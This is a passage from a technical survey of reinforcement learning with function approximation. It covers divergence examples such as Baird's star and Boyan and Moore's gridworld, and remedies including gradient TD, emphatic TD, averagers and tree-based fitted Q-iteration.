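On-policy, c is 1 and every γ below 1 is allowed. Suppose the evaluated chain is a random walk that steps left and right with equal probability, but the data come from a walk that steps right 55% of the time. Then c is 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, and the guarantee holds only for γ below 0.9. At γ = 0.99, c has to stay below about 1.02. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so TD(0) may well converge even when it isn't met. A more general lemma in the same paper doesn't require reversibility. For the two-state chain with equal sampling, it guarantees convergence for γ below 2/3 with any features. With the features 1 and 2, TD(0) converges for every γ below 5/6.

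Kara (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes*, drops the Markov assumption, which often fails in practice because the learner sees only part of the situation, such as the last few readings of a sensor. Kara proves that linear TD(0) still converges if long-run averages converge, the influence of the past fades quickly enough and the average matrix A is positive definite. The limit is the projected fixed point of an artificial Markov process with the same long-run transition frequencies as the observed data. When the learner uses a short memory in place of the true state, the error bound has one part for the limits of the features and another for the information the memory leaves out. The result applies only to evaluating a fixed policy; linear Q-learning has no such general guarantee, even when the states are Markov.

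## Baird's star: divergence although the true values can be represented

Estimates can diverge even when the approximator has enough weights to represent the true values. Baird (1995) showed this in *Residual Algorithms* with a six-state problem known as the star. In the two-state example, too few weights could be the reason for the divergence, since both states share one weight and the second estimate is always twice the first.

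States 1 to 5 are the points of the star and state 6 is its centre. Every state leads to state 6, including state 6 itself. All rewards are zero, so all true values are zero. The estimates are

V̂(i) = w₀ + 2wᵢ for i = 1, …, 5

V̂(6) = 2w₀ + w₆

With seven weights for six states, these formulas can represent any value function. One way is to set w₀ to 0, each of w₁ to w₅ to half the desired value of its state, and w₆ to the desired value of state 6. Many choices of weights give the true values, including setting every weight to 0, or setting w₀ = 2, w₁ to w₅ = −1 and w₆ = −4.

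### One sweep and many

Suppose γ = 0.9 and α = 0.01, the weights w₀ to w₅ start at 1, and w₆ starts at 10. The estimates are then 3 at each point and 12 at the centre. The target is the same everywhere, 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, so the TD error is 7.8 at each point and −1.2 at the centre. One sweep of semi-gradient TD(0), which updates all six states from these estimates, makes three kinds of change:

- w₀ changes by 0.01 × (5 × 7.8 − 2 × 1.2) = 0.366, to 1.366.
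- Each of w₁ to w₅ changes by 0.01 × 2 × 7.8 = 0.156, to 1.156.
- w₆ changes by 0.01 × (−1.2) = −0.012, to 9.988.

The centre's estimate rises to 2 × 1.366 + 9.988 = 12.72, although its true value is 0. This happens because the states share the weight w₀. Updates at the five points increase w₀ as they move the points' estimates toward the centre's, and only the update at the centre decreases it. Since w₀ has a coefficient of 2 in the centre's estimate, each increase in w₀ raises that estimate by twice as much.

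One rising sweep doesn't prove divergence, though. The five points start equal and stay equal, so two numbers describe the whole process: the estimate u at each point and the estimate c at the centre. A sweep changes them by

Δu = α[(11γ − 2)c − 9u]

Δc = α[(15γ − 5)c − 10u]

For small step sizes, this pair of equations is unstable when 15γ − 14 is positive, which means γ above about 0.933. At γ = 0.9 the centre's estimate climbs to about 41, then swings back and forth around zero with shrinking amplitude. At γ = 0.99 it really does diverge:

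| Sweep | V̂(6) at γ = 0.9 | V̂(6) at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 12.7 | 12.9 |
| 100 | 37.9 | 143 |
| 275 | −25.4 | 698 |
| 500 | 14.7 | 2,570 |
| 1,000 | −0.9 | 10,200 |

The approximator can fit the targets exactly. If the learner did so on each sweep, it would be doing ordinary value iteration, and the estimates would converge for every γ below 1. But a small gradient step moves the shared weights only part of the way toward an exact fit, and it makes the wrong part of the change first.

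### Two actions and Q-learning

Once the star's chain reaches the centre, it never leaves, so updating all states equally requires choosing them separately from the chain. Adding a second action removes this requirement. In the seven-state form that most later work uses, six points surround a centre, state 7. The "solid" action leads to the centre, and the "dashed" action leads to one of the six points at random. An agent that chooses "dashed" with probability 6/7 is equally likely to be in any of the seven states after each step. Its data form one continuous trajectory, but the policy it evaluates always chooses "solid". With the same pattern of estimates as before, TD(0) diverges for γ above 15/17, or about 0.88.

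Q-learning can diverge on the same trajectory when the action values of "solid" follow the star's formulas and "dashed" has a separate weight in each state. As long as "solid" has the larger estimate at the centre, the target for every solid action is γ times that estimate, as in the star. At γ = 0.99, with the starting weights used above for "solid" and zeros for "dashed", "solid" keeps the larger estimate and all the solid values grow without bound. The agent tries every action in every state repeatedly, so Watkins and Dayan's theorem would guarantee convergence if the values were stored in a table.

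The star became a standard test for off-policy algorithms. In *Baird Counterexample is Solved*, Yao (2023) counted about 3,000 papers that had mentioned the star by August 2023.

### Descending the Bellman residual

As a remedy, Baird proposed residual-gradient algorithms, which perform true gradient descent on the mean squared Bellman residual. The Bellman residual of a state is the expected TD error there, and it is zero in every state only for the true values. When each state has only one possible successor, this method adds the term −γ∇V̂(s′) that semi-gradient TD leaves out.

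On the star, the extra term lowers the centre's value while the points' values rise. From the same starting weights, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.01, one sweep lowers V̂(6) from 12 to 11.02. With a fixed distribution of updates and suitably small steps, the squared residual keeps falling, so the values can't grow without bound as they do under the direct method.

However, learning is slower with the residual-gradient update than with the direct update. For a state that leads back to itself with zero reward and has its own table entry, the direct update shrinks the estimate by a fraction α(1−γ), and the residual-gradient update by α(1−γ)². At γ = 0.99, the residual-gradient update is 100 times slower. It also pulls later estimates towards earlier ones, as in the example of states A and B, which slows learning further.

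Baird therefore proposed a mixture, with a weight m between 0 and 1:

w ← w + αδ[∇V̂(s) − mγ∇V̂(s′)]

Setting m = 0 gives the direct method and m = 1 the pure residual gradient. The mixture keeps the guarantee if m is large enough. Let d be the direct step and g the residual-gradient step, each averaged over the states. The mixed step (1−m)d + mg still leads downhill if its inner product with g is positive. If d·g is already positive, any m works. Otherwise m has to exceed

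−d·g / (g·g − d·g)

In Baird's simulations, the direct method never solved the star. Mixtures solved it, but the learning time grew without bound as m fell toward about 0.103. Pure residual descent was slow on a chain problem called the "hall". A mixture can do reasonably well on both problems if m stays above the threshold below which the direct part makes the weights diverge. That threshold depends on the problem.

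The guarantee also assumes that the distribution of training data stays fixed. Baird and Moore wrote in *Gradient Descent for General Reinforcement Learning* (1998) that this condition is rarely practical, because an agent that mostly follows its own estimates changes its data whenever the estimates change. Their algorithm, VAPS (value and policy search), also accounts for how the weights affect which states the agent visits. If the policy is a smooth function of the weights and the weights stay bounded, VAPS converges even while the policy changes, though not necessarily to the best solution.

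### Two next states for one gradient

When transitions are random, even computing the residual gradient is difficult. The squared residual in a state is (E[δ])², where the expectation is over possible next states. Half its gradient is E[δ]·E[∇δ]. Because δ and ∇δ both depend on the next state, the learner needs two independent next states from the same starting state to estimate this product without bias. A simulator can return to the starting state and draw a second sample, but an agent acting in the world observes only one next state per visit.

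Reusing the same next state in both factors gives the gradient of E[δ²] instead, which equals (E[δ])² plus the variance of δ. The variance term penalises giving different values to different successors, even when their true values differ. *Fast Gradient-Descent Methods for Temporal-Difference Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Sutton, Maei and colleagues, 2009) illustrates this with a three-state example. Episodes start in A and move to B or C with equal probability. Episodes that go through B end with a reward of 1, and those that go through C end with a reward of 0. With no discounting, the true values are 1/2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C.

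Suppose the estimates are 1/2 for A, 1 − x for B and x for C. In every episode, the TD error has size 1/2 − x on the first step and x on the second. The sum of squares, (1/2 − x)² + x², is smallest at x = 1/4. Descent with reused samples therefore converges to 3/4 for B and 1/4 for C, even though the learner has a separate table entry for each state and unlimited data.

Baird and Moore list three options when the model is unknown. The learner can learn a model and draw the second sample from it, search its past transitions for another visit to the same state and action, or ignore the bias. They considered ignoring the bias acceptable in practice. In very large problems, the search would usually find only the original transition, which gives the same result as ignoring the bias.

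### A small residual with wrong values

Minimizing the mean squared Bellman residual can give the wrong values even with a second sample. We can split A into two states, A₁ and A₂, which look identical to the learner and so share an estimate. Half the episodes start in A₁ and go to B, and half start in A₂ and go to C. Every transition is now deterministic, so a second sample would be the same as the first. The residual is smallest when the estimates for B and C are 3/4 and 1/4, but their true values are 1 and 0.

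In both versions, the learner observes A, then B or C with equal probability, then the reward. The estimates for B and C with the smallest true residual are 1 and 0 in the first version and 3/4 and 1/4 in the second. The learner cannot determine from any amount of such data which pair minimises the residual. Ordinary TD gives 1 and 0 in both versions.

When γ is close to 1, the residual can also be small even though the error is large. If every estimate is too high by 1, each target is too high by γ, so the residual is only 1 − γ, or 0.01 at γ = 0.99. A learner that monitors its residual may stop improving long before its values are right.

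### Gradient TD

Sutton and others still used a true gradient, but of a different error. TD's fixed point satisfies Φw = ΠTΦw, so they minimised the distance between the two sides, called the projected Bellman error. It excludes any part of the residual that the features cannot represent. In the example with A₁ and A₂, it is zero at the correct values for B and C.

In the notation of the previous section, the average TD update is E[δφ] = b − Aw. Let C = E[φφᵀ], which is the matrix ΦᵀDΦ. Substituting the formula for the projection gives

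PBE(w) = (b − Aw)ᵀ C⁻¹ (b − Aw)

Half the negative gradient of this expression is AᵀC⁻¹(b − Aw). On average, a gradient descent step therefore changes w by −αAᵀC⁻¹A times its distance from the fixed point, where ordinary TD has A in place of AᵀC⁻¹A. If A and C have inverses, AᵀC⁻¹A is positive definite whatever the distribution of the data. In the two-state example with equal updates and γ = 0.9, A is −0.2 and C is 2.5. TD makes w grow at a rate of 0.2α per update, while the new rule shrinks it at a rate of (0.2²/2.5)α = 0.016α, less than a tenth as fast.

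The gradient still contains a product of expectations. The solution is to learn one part of the product separately. Let h be a second vector of weights that approximates C⁻¹E[δφ]. These are the least-squares weights for predicting the TD error from the features, so an ordinary regression rule can learn them:

h ← h + β(δ − φᵀh)φ

The remaining factor is Aᵀ = E[(φ − γφ′)φᵀ], which the learner can sample from a single transition. This gives the algorithm GTD2:

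w ← w + α(φ − γφ′)(φᵀh)

Alternatively, write Aᵀ as C − γE[φ′φᵀ]. The C cancels its inverse, and the gradient becomes E[δφ] − γE[φ′φᵀ]h. Sampling this gives TDC, or TD with gradient correction:

w ← w + α[δφ − γφ′(φᵀh)]

The first part is the TD update. The second lowers the next state's estimate in proportion to the predicted TD error. Baird's method made the same kind of correction using the observed error. Both algorithms take roughly twice as much computation as TD, but unlike LSTD's, their computation grows only linearly with the number of features.

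Sutton and colleagues proved that both algorithms converge to the TD fixed point with probability 1 if the transitions are independent samples with bounded second moments and A and C are invertible. The step sizes α and β can keep a fixed ratio in the proof for GTD2, but the proof for TDC requires α to become negligible relative to β, so that h has effectively settled before w moves. *A Convergent O(n) Temporal-difference Algorithm* (Sutton, Maei and Szepesvári, 2008) introduced an earlier algorithm, GTD, which descends the squared length of E[δφ] without the factor C⁻¹.

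On four small on-policy problems, GTD was the slowest, GTD2 was clearly faster, and TDC roughly matched TD. The 2009 experiments also included 9×9 Go, with almost a million features sharing 63,303 weights. The order was the same there, although the differences among the best three were probably not significant. These tests show that the correction need not slow learning much where TD already works. The only off-policy test was the seven-state star at γ = 0.99, where TD diverged and the gradient methods reduced the projected error.

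### Why TDC stalls on the star

The projected error can be close to zero while the values are still wrong. Yao found this when running TDC on the seven-state star at γ = 0.9. Even with the best pair of step sizes, the root-mean-square value error was above 2 after 10,000 steps. Many other pairs made the estimates oscillate widely or diverge.

The estimates at the six points matched their target, 0.9 times the centre's estimate, but the centre's estimate was wrong. If the centre's estimate is 2.3 and the points' estimates are 2.07, the TD error is zero at the points and −0.23 at the centre. The root-mean-square residual is then only 0.087, while the root-mean-square value error is 2.1. The star's features can represent every value function, so the projection changes nothing and the projected error equals the Bellman residual. The projected error can therefore be small while the value error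 is large, which is the same weakness that Baird's objective has.

Yao also found why progress was so slow. The helper weights h soon predicted the TD errors δ almost perfectly, and once φᵀh is close to δ, TDC's update becomes the residual-gradient update. At the centre, each update then multiplies the estimate by 1 − 5α(1−γ)². With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.9, this factor is 0.99975, so halving the error takes about 2,800 updates. With γ = 0.99, it would take about 277,000.

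The convergence theorem does not strictly cover the star, because it requires A and C to be invertible, and having eight weights for seven states makes both singular. In Yao's experiment, the variant TDRC (TD with regularized corrections), which adds a penalty to keep h small, learned much faster. Yao's algorithm, Impression GTD, returns to GTD's objective and uses stored transitions and a single step size. It brought the value error close to zero, and Yao proved that the error shrinks at a geometric rate on this problem.

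### Emphatic TD

Emphatic TD, which Sutton, Mahmood and White published in 2016, leaves the TD update alone and changes how much each state counts. It relies on importance sampling, which weights each update by the ratio ρ between the probabilities of the chosen action under the evaluated policy and under the policy that generated the data. In the seven-state star, ρ is 7 for "solid" and 0 for "dashed". These ratios correct the transitions, but they leave the mix of starting states as it was. Emphatic TD corrects that mix with a running quantity M, the emphasis:

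M ← 1 + γρM, where ρ comes from the previous action

w ← w + αMρδφ, where ρ comes from the current action

A state gains emphasis if the evaluated policy would have led to it from states the learner has already updated. The agent reaches the six points only through "dashed", which the evaluated policy never takes, so the emphasis M is 1 at each of them. At the centre, the average emphasis is (1 + 6γ)/(1 − γ), which is 694 at γ = 0.99. The centre's downward push on w₀ now far outweighs the upward push from the six points.

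The argument works for any policy whose actions all appear in the data. Let d(s) be the share of updates made in state s, let f(s) be d(s) times the average emphasis in s, and let F be the diagonal matrix with entries f(s). In the matrix F(I − γP), the row for s sums to (1−γ)f(s) and the column for s sums to d(s). Both sums are positive, and no off-diagonal entry is positive. The matrix is therefore positive definite, so the average update is stable for any linearly independent features.

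On the star, the average updates bring the values to zero, but individual simulations can behave very differently. Taking the solid action k times in a row has probability 1/7ᵏ and multiplies the emphasis by (7γ)ᵏ. The contribution to the mean is therefore γᵏ, which shrinks as k grows, but the contribution to the mean square is (7γ²)ᵏ, which at γ = 0.99 grows almost sevenfold with each step. The variance is therefore unbounded, and simulations of the actual algorithm on this problem hardly ever give consistent results.

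### Attempts with deep networks

Most deep reinforcement learning still uses semi-gradient updates because they are simpler and often faster than gradient TD methods and don't need a second set of weights or a second step size. Deep Q-networks, for example, use semi-gradient updates and add other techniques to stabilize them. The original gradient TD algorithms were also limited to linear function approximation, and the first extension to neural networks required second derivatives.

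Andrew Patterson and colleagues removed that requirement in 2022. Their starting point is that x² is the largest value of 2xh − h² over all numbers h, reached at h = x. Replacing the squared residual in each state in this way gives the objective

max over h of Σₛ d(s)[2δ̄(s)h(s) − h(s)²]

where δ̄(s) is the expected TD error in s and h is now a function. If h can be any function, this is the mean squared Bellman residual. If h must be linear in the same features as a linear V̂, it is the projected error from above. A second neural network can also play the part of h, and then no product of expectations remains to be sampled.

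*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces* (Elelimy, Daley et al., 2025) extends this objective from one-step targets to the averaged n-step targets of TD(λ), which carry information about rewards back to earlier states faster. The paper introduces two algorithms that use the extended objective. Gradient PPO changes the critic in proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method that trains a policy together with the critic, a value function used to evaluate the policy's actions. QRC(λ) is a form of Q-learning that updates after every step and stores no past data.

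Gradient PPO clearly beat PPO on two of four simulated robot tasks (Ant and HalfCheetah) and performed about the same on the other two, with 30 runs each. It ran at the same speed as PPO. QRC(λ) beat both ordinary Q(λ) and StreamQ, a recent method that learns without stored data, on all five games of MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games.

The PPO comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers tuned Gradient PPO on these tasks but ran PPO with its usual default settings. The critic also learned from on-policy trajectories, to avoid the variance of importance sampling, so the experiment provides little evidence about the off-policy divergence that gradient TD was designed to prevent. The Q-learning comparison is fairer to the older method, because the researchers gave Q(λ) the same kind of tuning as QRC(λ).

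Elelimy and colleagues expect the multistep form of GTD2 to reach a local optimum, because it follows the gradient of the objective directly. In their experiments, however, the regularized form of TDC worked better, although nobody had proved that TDC converges with nonlinear networks. *Rethinking Neural Network Learning Rates* (2026) takes a step towards such a proof by deriving the gradients for TDC with a two-layer network and analysing convergence when the layers learn at different rates and the weights stay within bounds. The objective is only weakly convex, so it can still have poor local minima. *Behavior-Induced Mirror-Prox Temporal-Difference Learning for Faster Off-Policy Prediction* (2026) aims to speed up learning with mirror-prox, an optimization method for problems that minimise over one set of variables while maximising over another, as gradient TD does with w and h.

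## A gridworld and a car on a hill: fitting every step of value iteration

TD learning diverges on the star because each gradient step moves the weights only part of the way towards the targets. An obvious remedy, called fitted value iteration, is to compute targets for many states at once, fit the function to them as closely as possible, and only then compute new targets. Szepesvari and Munos define the next function as the projection of TV, or of an estimate of TV, onto the chosen class of functions.

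In 1995, Boyan and Moore, in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, reported that this method often fails on very simple problems. Their main test problems had continuous states, a known model, deterministic moves and no discounting. Each action has a cost, and V\*(s) is the lowest total cost of reaching a goal from s, so lower values are better. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw a set of sample states and give each the value 0.
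2. Fit a function V̂ to the current values.
3. Give each sample state outside the goal the new value minₐ[cost(s,a) + V̂(s′)], where s′ is the state that a leads to. Goal states keep the value 0.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values stop changing.

Boyan and Moore distinguished four outcomes:

- Good convergence: V̂ is accurate in every round and reaches V\*.
- Lucky convergence: V̂ is inaccurate along the way, but the final greedy policy is still optimal.
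- Bad convergence: the values settle, but they and the policy are poor.
- Divergence: small fitting errors grow from round to round, and the values never settle.

They tried linear and quadratic regression, a neural network, and locally weighted regression, which fits a separate small regression around each state and gives nearby samples the most weight. A dash means they reported no result.

| Task | Linear | Quadratic | Locally weighted | Neural network |
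|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | lucky | diverged | good | lucky |
| Gridworld with puddles | – | – | diverged | diverged |
| Car on the hill | – | – | good | diverged |

### A linear answer that regression can miss

The gridworld is a square with coordinates x and y between 0 and 1 and a goal in the upper right corner. Each action moves the agent 0.05 in one of the four compass directions and costs 0.5. Crossing the full width takes 20 steps and costs 10, so

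V\*(x,y) = 20 − 10x − 10y

A linear function with three coefficients represents V\* exactly. Yet with 256 random sample states, linear regression took over 500 rounds to converge. Quadratic regression diverged, even though it can also represent V\*.

The difficulty is in fitting the intermediate functions that value iteration produces. After k rounds, exact value iteration gives the lowest cost of any k-step path. Apart from rounding to whole steps, this is the smaller of 0.5k and V\*(x,y), so its graph is a flat plateau with a slope down to the goal corner. The plateau shrinks as k grows and disappears after 40 rounds. Until then, neither a plane nor a quadratic can fit the function well.

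A corridor of five states illustrates what goes wrong. Suppose each step costs 1 and the goal is at one end. After one round from zero, the target is 0 at the goal and 1 everywhere else. The least-squares fits are:

| Distance from goal | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear fit | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Quadratic fit | 0.11 | 0.74 | 1.09 | 1.14 | 0.91 |

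The quadratic's squared error is 0.11, less than a third of the line's 0.40. But a quadratic that bends down at the goal and stays nearly flat in the middle must also bend down at the far end. An agent at distance 3 would therefore walk away from the goal, because the quadratic gives distance 4 a better value than distance 2. The line ranks the states correctly despite its larger error.

Later rounds correct the mistake in such a short corridor, but in Boyan and Moore's gridworld it grew. The quadratic underestimated the cost in the corner opposite the goal. The next round's targets were then computed as if that corner were a good place to go, and the underestimates spread and deepened. Boyan and Moore called the final policy "anti-optimal" because it led away from the goal.

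### Realizability and Bellman completeness

A class of functions satisfies realizability if it contains the true value function. It satisfies Bellman completeness if applying the Bellman operator to any function in the class gives another function in the class. Completeness guarantees that the class contains every target that could arise during fitted value iteration, which realizability alone does not.

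Linear functions on the gridworld satisfy only the first condition. The zero function is linear, but applying T to it once gives a function that is 0 in the goal region and 0.5 everywhere else, which is not linear. *Finite-Time Bounds for Average-Reward Fitted Q-Iteration* (2025) measures such failures by the inherent Bellman error, which is the largest distance between the backup of any function in the class and the function in the class nearest to that backup. Completeness means this error is zero. Here it is at least 0.25 in the largest-error norm, because a linear function cannot jump by 0.5 at the edge of the goal.

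The two-state example with estimates w and 2w has the same defect, because T gives both states the same value. With equal weights and γ = 0.9, each fit multiplies w by 1.08, so full fitting diverges as TD does. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, use this kind of example to stress that value estimates can diverge even with unlimited data and perfect optimization. The star's class, by contrast, is complete because it contains every function.

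In ordinary regression, a richer class can always approximate the target at least as well, but Jiang and Xie point out that enlarging a class can destroy completeness. In the two-state example, the class that contains only the zero function is complete. Adding all the pairs (w, 2w) makes it incomplete, and adding every other function makes it complete again. A designer therefore can't assume that a bigger model will make value iteration safer.

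Some problems guarantee completeness through their structure. Suppose the reward is φ(s,a)·θ and the transition probability is φ(s,a)·ψ(s′), for known features φ. Backing up any function V then gives

φ(s,a)·[θ + γ Σₛ′ ψ(s′)V(s′)]

which is again linear in the features. Such a problem is a linear MDP. According to *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026), the completeness assumption comes from a 2008 analysis of fitted value iteration by Munos and Szepesvári, and later lower bounds showed that realizability is not enough even with well-spread data.

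### Puddles, a hill and simulated rollouts

Polynomials are global, so a change in one corner affects the whole surface. Divergence doesn't require this, because locally weighted regression also diverged once Boyan and Moore added two oval puddles with a penalty for crossing, even though it could fit the true V\* of this task almost perfectly.

In the car-on-the-hill task, the engine is too weak to climb directly from a slow start, so the car must first reverse up the opposite slope. V\* jumps at the speed below which the car needs this detour. Locally weighted regression converged, but a neural network with 80 hidden units diverged, even with 2,000 passes through the data in every round.

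Boyan and Moore's alternative, Grow-Support, requires only that the approximator can represent V\*. It keeps a support set of states whose costs it has confirmed, starting with the goal states, and fits V̂ only to these. For every other sample state, it tries each action and then simulates the greedy policy from the resulting state. If the simulation reaches the goal at no more than the predicted cost plus a small tolerance, Grow-Support adds the state to the support with the cost of the actual path. No target depends on an unconfirmed estimate, so fitting errors cannot compound.

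With quadratic regression on the gridworld, the support grew from 4 states to 12 and then to all 256 in three rounds, because a fit that was accurate near the goal was accurate everywhere. On the puddle task, all but three states joined the support within five rounds. On the hill, 50 states near the jump never joined, but the policy was optimal within the support. Grow-Support found near-optimal policies for every combination in the table above, often with less computation than value iteration. However, it needs a simulator, and the published version handles only deterministic problems. Random transitions would require many simulations per state.

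### Sutton's reply

Sutton's 1996 reply, which has the same main title, *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, reported good results on all three tasks while still bootstrapping. Sutton used SARSA with tile coding, also known as CMAC, which lays several coarse grids over the state space, each slightly offset. A state falls into one cell of each grid, and its estimate is the sum of those cells' weights. The puddle task used five 5×5 grids, or 125 weights per action, and the car task used ten 9×9 grids, or 810. The same method learned to swing up the acrobot, a two-link robot with a motor only at the middle joint. That task has four state variables and used 18,648 cells.

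The setups differed in more than the approximator:

| | Boyan and Moore | Sutton |
|---|---|---|
| Approximator | mostly global | local, fixed cells |
| States updated | a fixed random sample | those the agent visits |
| Target | best action under V̂ | the action the agent takes next |
| Model | known | not needed |

Sutton named the first two differences as the most important, but the experiments changed everything at once, so they cannot separate the effects. Locality alone doesn't explain the results, because locally weighted regression diverged on the puddle task. On-policy data probably helped, since the agent keeps visiting the states that its own estimates make attractive. If its estimate for the far corner is too optimistic, the agent goes there, is penalized for every step and corrects the estimate.

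Sutton also tested whether actual outcomes make better targets than estimates. Across four tasks, TD(λ) and SARSA(λ) did best at intermediate values of λ and worst at λ = 1, which uses complete returns. Sutton took this as evidence against rollouts. But on the car and puddle tasks, Sutton measured average performance over the first 20 or 40 trials, which favors fast learning and reveals little about the final policy. Grow-Support's rollouts also differ from λ = 1, because Grow-Support uses them to test a prediction in a noise-free simulator before learning from it.

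SARSA has no general guarantee of convergence. In *Stable Fitted Reinforcement Learning*, Gordon constructed a problem with two paths to a goal. The final step costs 1 on the upper path and 2 on the lower, but both final steps share one estimate. The first actions on the two paths therefore look equally good on average, and the agent's preference between them depends on chance. While it prefers the upper path, the shared estimate falls towards 1. When it switches to the lower path, the estimate rises towards 2. This oscillation never ends, even if the step size is reduced. In *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*, Gordon later proved that the weights of two popular algorithms, one of them the one-step form of SARSA, stay within a bounded region, so they may oscillate but cannot grow without limit.

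### Approximators that never exaggerate

A different way to get a guarantee is to restrict the approximator. Gordon (1995), in *Stable Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming*, proved convergence for a wide class that includes k-nearest-neighbour averaging. Such an approximator, an "averager", estimates each state by

V̂(s) = Σᵢ kᵢ(s)vᵢ

where vᵢ is the target at sample state i and the weights kᵢ(s) are non-negative, sum to 1 and do not depend on the targets. If two sets of targets differ by at most d, their averages also differ by at most d. Fitting is thus a non-expansion in the largest-difference norm. T shrinks the largest difference by a factor of γ and the averager cannot enlarge it again, so the combined step is still a contraction with a single fixed point.

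Regression lacks this property. If we fit a straight line to targets at positions 0, 1 and 2, then change the targets by −1, 1 and 1, the line's value at position 2 changes by 4/3. Multiplying by γ = 0.9 gives 1.2, which is still larger than 1, so a difference can grow over a full round. In extracts on SciSpace, Gordon calls this effect exaggeration and gives it as the main reason for divergence.

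Gordon also interpreted the method as solving a slightly different problem exactly. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so we can treat them as probabilities. In the altered MDP, after every move, the agent is transferred from s′ to sample state i with probability kᵢ(s′). Exact value iteration on this MDP performs the same calculations as the averager does on the original one. The estimates are therefore true values of some decision problem and can never exceed its largest possible return.

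Let ε be the largest error when the averager fits V\* itself. The distance from the fixed point to V\* is at most γ times that same distance, plus ε, and is therefore at most ε/(1−γ). This bound does not require completeness, so an averager only needs to represent V\* well. The theorem requires either discounting or a guarantee that every policy eventually reaches the goal. An agent in Boyan and Moore's gridworld could wander forever, so the undiscounted form of the theorem does not apply there.

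But averagers have limited expressive power. An averager's estimate always lies between the smallest and largest targets, so it cannot continue a trend beyond its samples. Grow-Support jumped from 12 confirmed states to 256 by continuing such a trend. To represent 20 − 10x − 10y with an error of at most 1, nearest-neighbour lookup on a regular grid needs a spacing of 0.1, or 121 points, while linear regression needs three coefficients. In ten dimensions, the same spacing requires 26 billion points.

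The guarantee also doesn't make the fixed point accurate. Wiering found that averaging updates do not diverge but can converge to wrong value functions. In tests with tile coding, averaging updates did better than standard updates when the discount factor was small and worse when it was large.

Van Roy and Tsitsiklis, in *Stable Linear Approximations to Dynamic Programming for Stochastic Control Problems*, saw "a huge gap" between these simple schemes and the neural networks in practical use. They narrowed it slightly by proving convergence for any linear class on which T shrinks the ordinary Euclidean distance between functions. One such class is the linear functions of position on a grid where each move changes one coordinate by at most one step. To meet the condition, the grid needs at least 6/(1−γ²) + 3 positions per side, which is 35 at γ = 0.9 and 305 at γ = 0.99. With 21 positions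 per side, the spacing of Boyan and Moore's steps, the condition holds only for γ up to about 0.82.

### Fitted Q-iteration with trees

Gordon's fitted value iteration needs a model to compute its targets. *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning* (Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel, 2005) removed this requirement by fitting Q instead of V. Its algorithm, fitted Q-iteration, starts with a fixed set of recorded transitions (s, a, r, s′) and Q̂ = 0. In each round, it computes the target r + γ maxₐ′ Q̂(s′,a′) for every transition, then fits a new Q̂ to these targets using any regression method.

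They mainly used regression trees, which divide the states and actions into regions and predict the average target in each. A tree is an averager as long as its regions stay the same from round to round. If the algorithm rebuilds the tree to fit each new set of targets, the contraction argument fails and the estimates may never settle. The estimates still cannot diverge to infinity, because an average of targets is no larger than the largest target. With rewards of size at most B, no estimate exceeds B/(1−γ).

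Ernst and colleagues tested this on a discounted version of the car on the hill, with a reward of 1 for reaching the top and −1 for going too far back or too fast. Random driving produced 1,000 episodes with 58,090 transitions in total, and only 18 of the episodes reached the top. The table shows the return after 50 rounds, averaged over a grid of starting states, for which the best possible value is 0.36.

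| Regression method | Guaranteed to converge | 1,000 episodes | 300 episodes | 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree, fixed splits (Kd-tree) | yes | 0.17 | 0.16 | −0.06 |
| 50 trees, random fixed splits | yes | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Nearest neighbours | yes | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Single tree, rebuilt (CART) | no | 0.23 | 0.13 | −0.26 |
| 50 trees, rebuilt (bagging) | no | 0.30 | 0.24 | −0.09 |
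| 50 trees, rebuilt (Extra-Trees) | no | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

With 1,000 episodes, the two best methods have no convergence guarantee. Rebuilding the trees lets them split where the current targets change, and averaging over 50 trees keeps the predictions steady. The advantage grew when Ernst and colleagues added up to ten irrelevant variables to the state. Nearest neighbours deteriorated fastest, while bagging and Extra-Trees hardly changed. Bagging did poorly with 100 episodes because only two transitions in that dataset had a reward of 1, and bagging builds each tree from a random resample that often omits them.

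Results with grids were more erratic. A function that is constant in each cell reached at best 0.21. One that interpolates linearly between grid points reached 0.25 on a 14×14 grid, but its estimates diverged on a 12×12 grid. Interpolating between fixed sample values is an averager, but here least squares chose the values at the grid points, and least squares can exaggerate changes in its targets. Stability therefore depends on how the method fits the function as well as on the function's shape.

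### Exact conditions for linear fits

For a fixed policy and linear features, the conditions for convergence are now known exactly. Wu, Greenwald and Parr (2025), in *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, showed that TD and fitted Q-iteration solve the same system Aw = b with different steps. In the notation of the earlier sections, and with linearly independent features, the average updates are

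TD: w ← w + α(b − Aw)

Fitted Q-iteration: w ← w + C⁻¹(b − Aw)

Fitted Q-iteration converges from every starting point exactly when all eigenvalues of I − C⁻¹A have magnitude below 1. TD with a small enough step size converges when all eigenvalues of A have positive real parts.

Neither condition implies the other. On the star, full fitting succeeds but TD fails. The reverse happens in the two-state example if the second feature is changed from 2 to −2, so that the estimates are w and −2w, and 95% of the data comes from state 1. At γ = 0.9, TD with α = 0.1 multiplies w by about 0.73 per average update and converges. Each full fit multiplies w by about −1.33, so the estimates alternate in sign and grow in magnitude. Fitting each target more thoroughly can therefore make learning less stable. An intermediate method takes several gradient steps towards a fixed target before recomputing it. In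 this example, w converges with up to 15 steps per target and diverges with 16 or more.

*Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) instead weights each transition by how often the evaluated policy would visit it. This makes the combined step contract in a suitable norm, much as on-policy sampling does for TD. The error is then at most a constant times the smallest error the class allows, even if the class is not complete. But this result applies only to a fixed policy. When each round takes a maximum over actions, the greedy policy can change with every fit, and the correct weights change with it.

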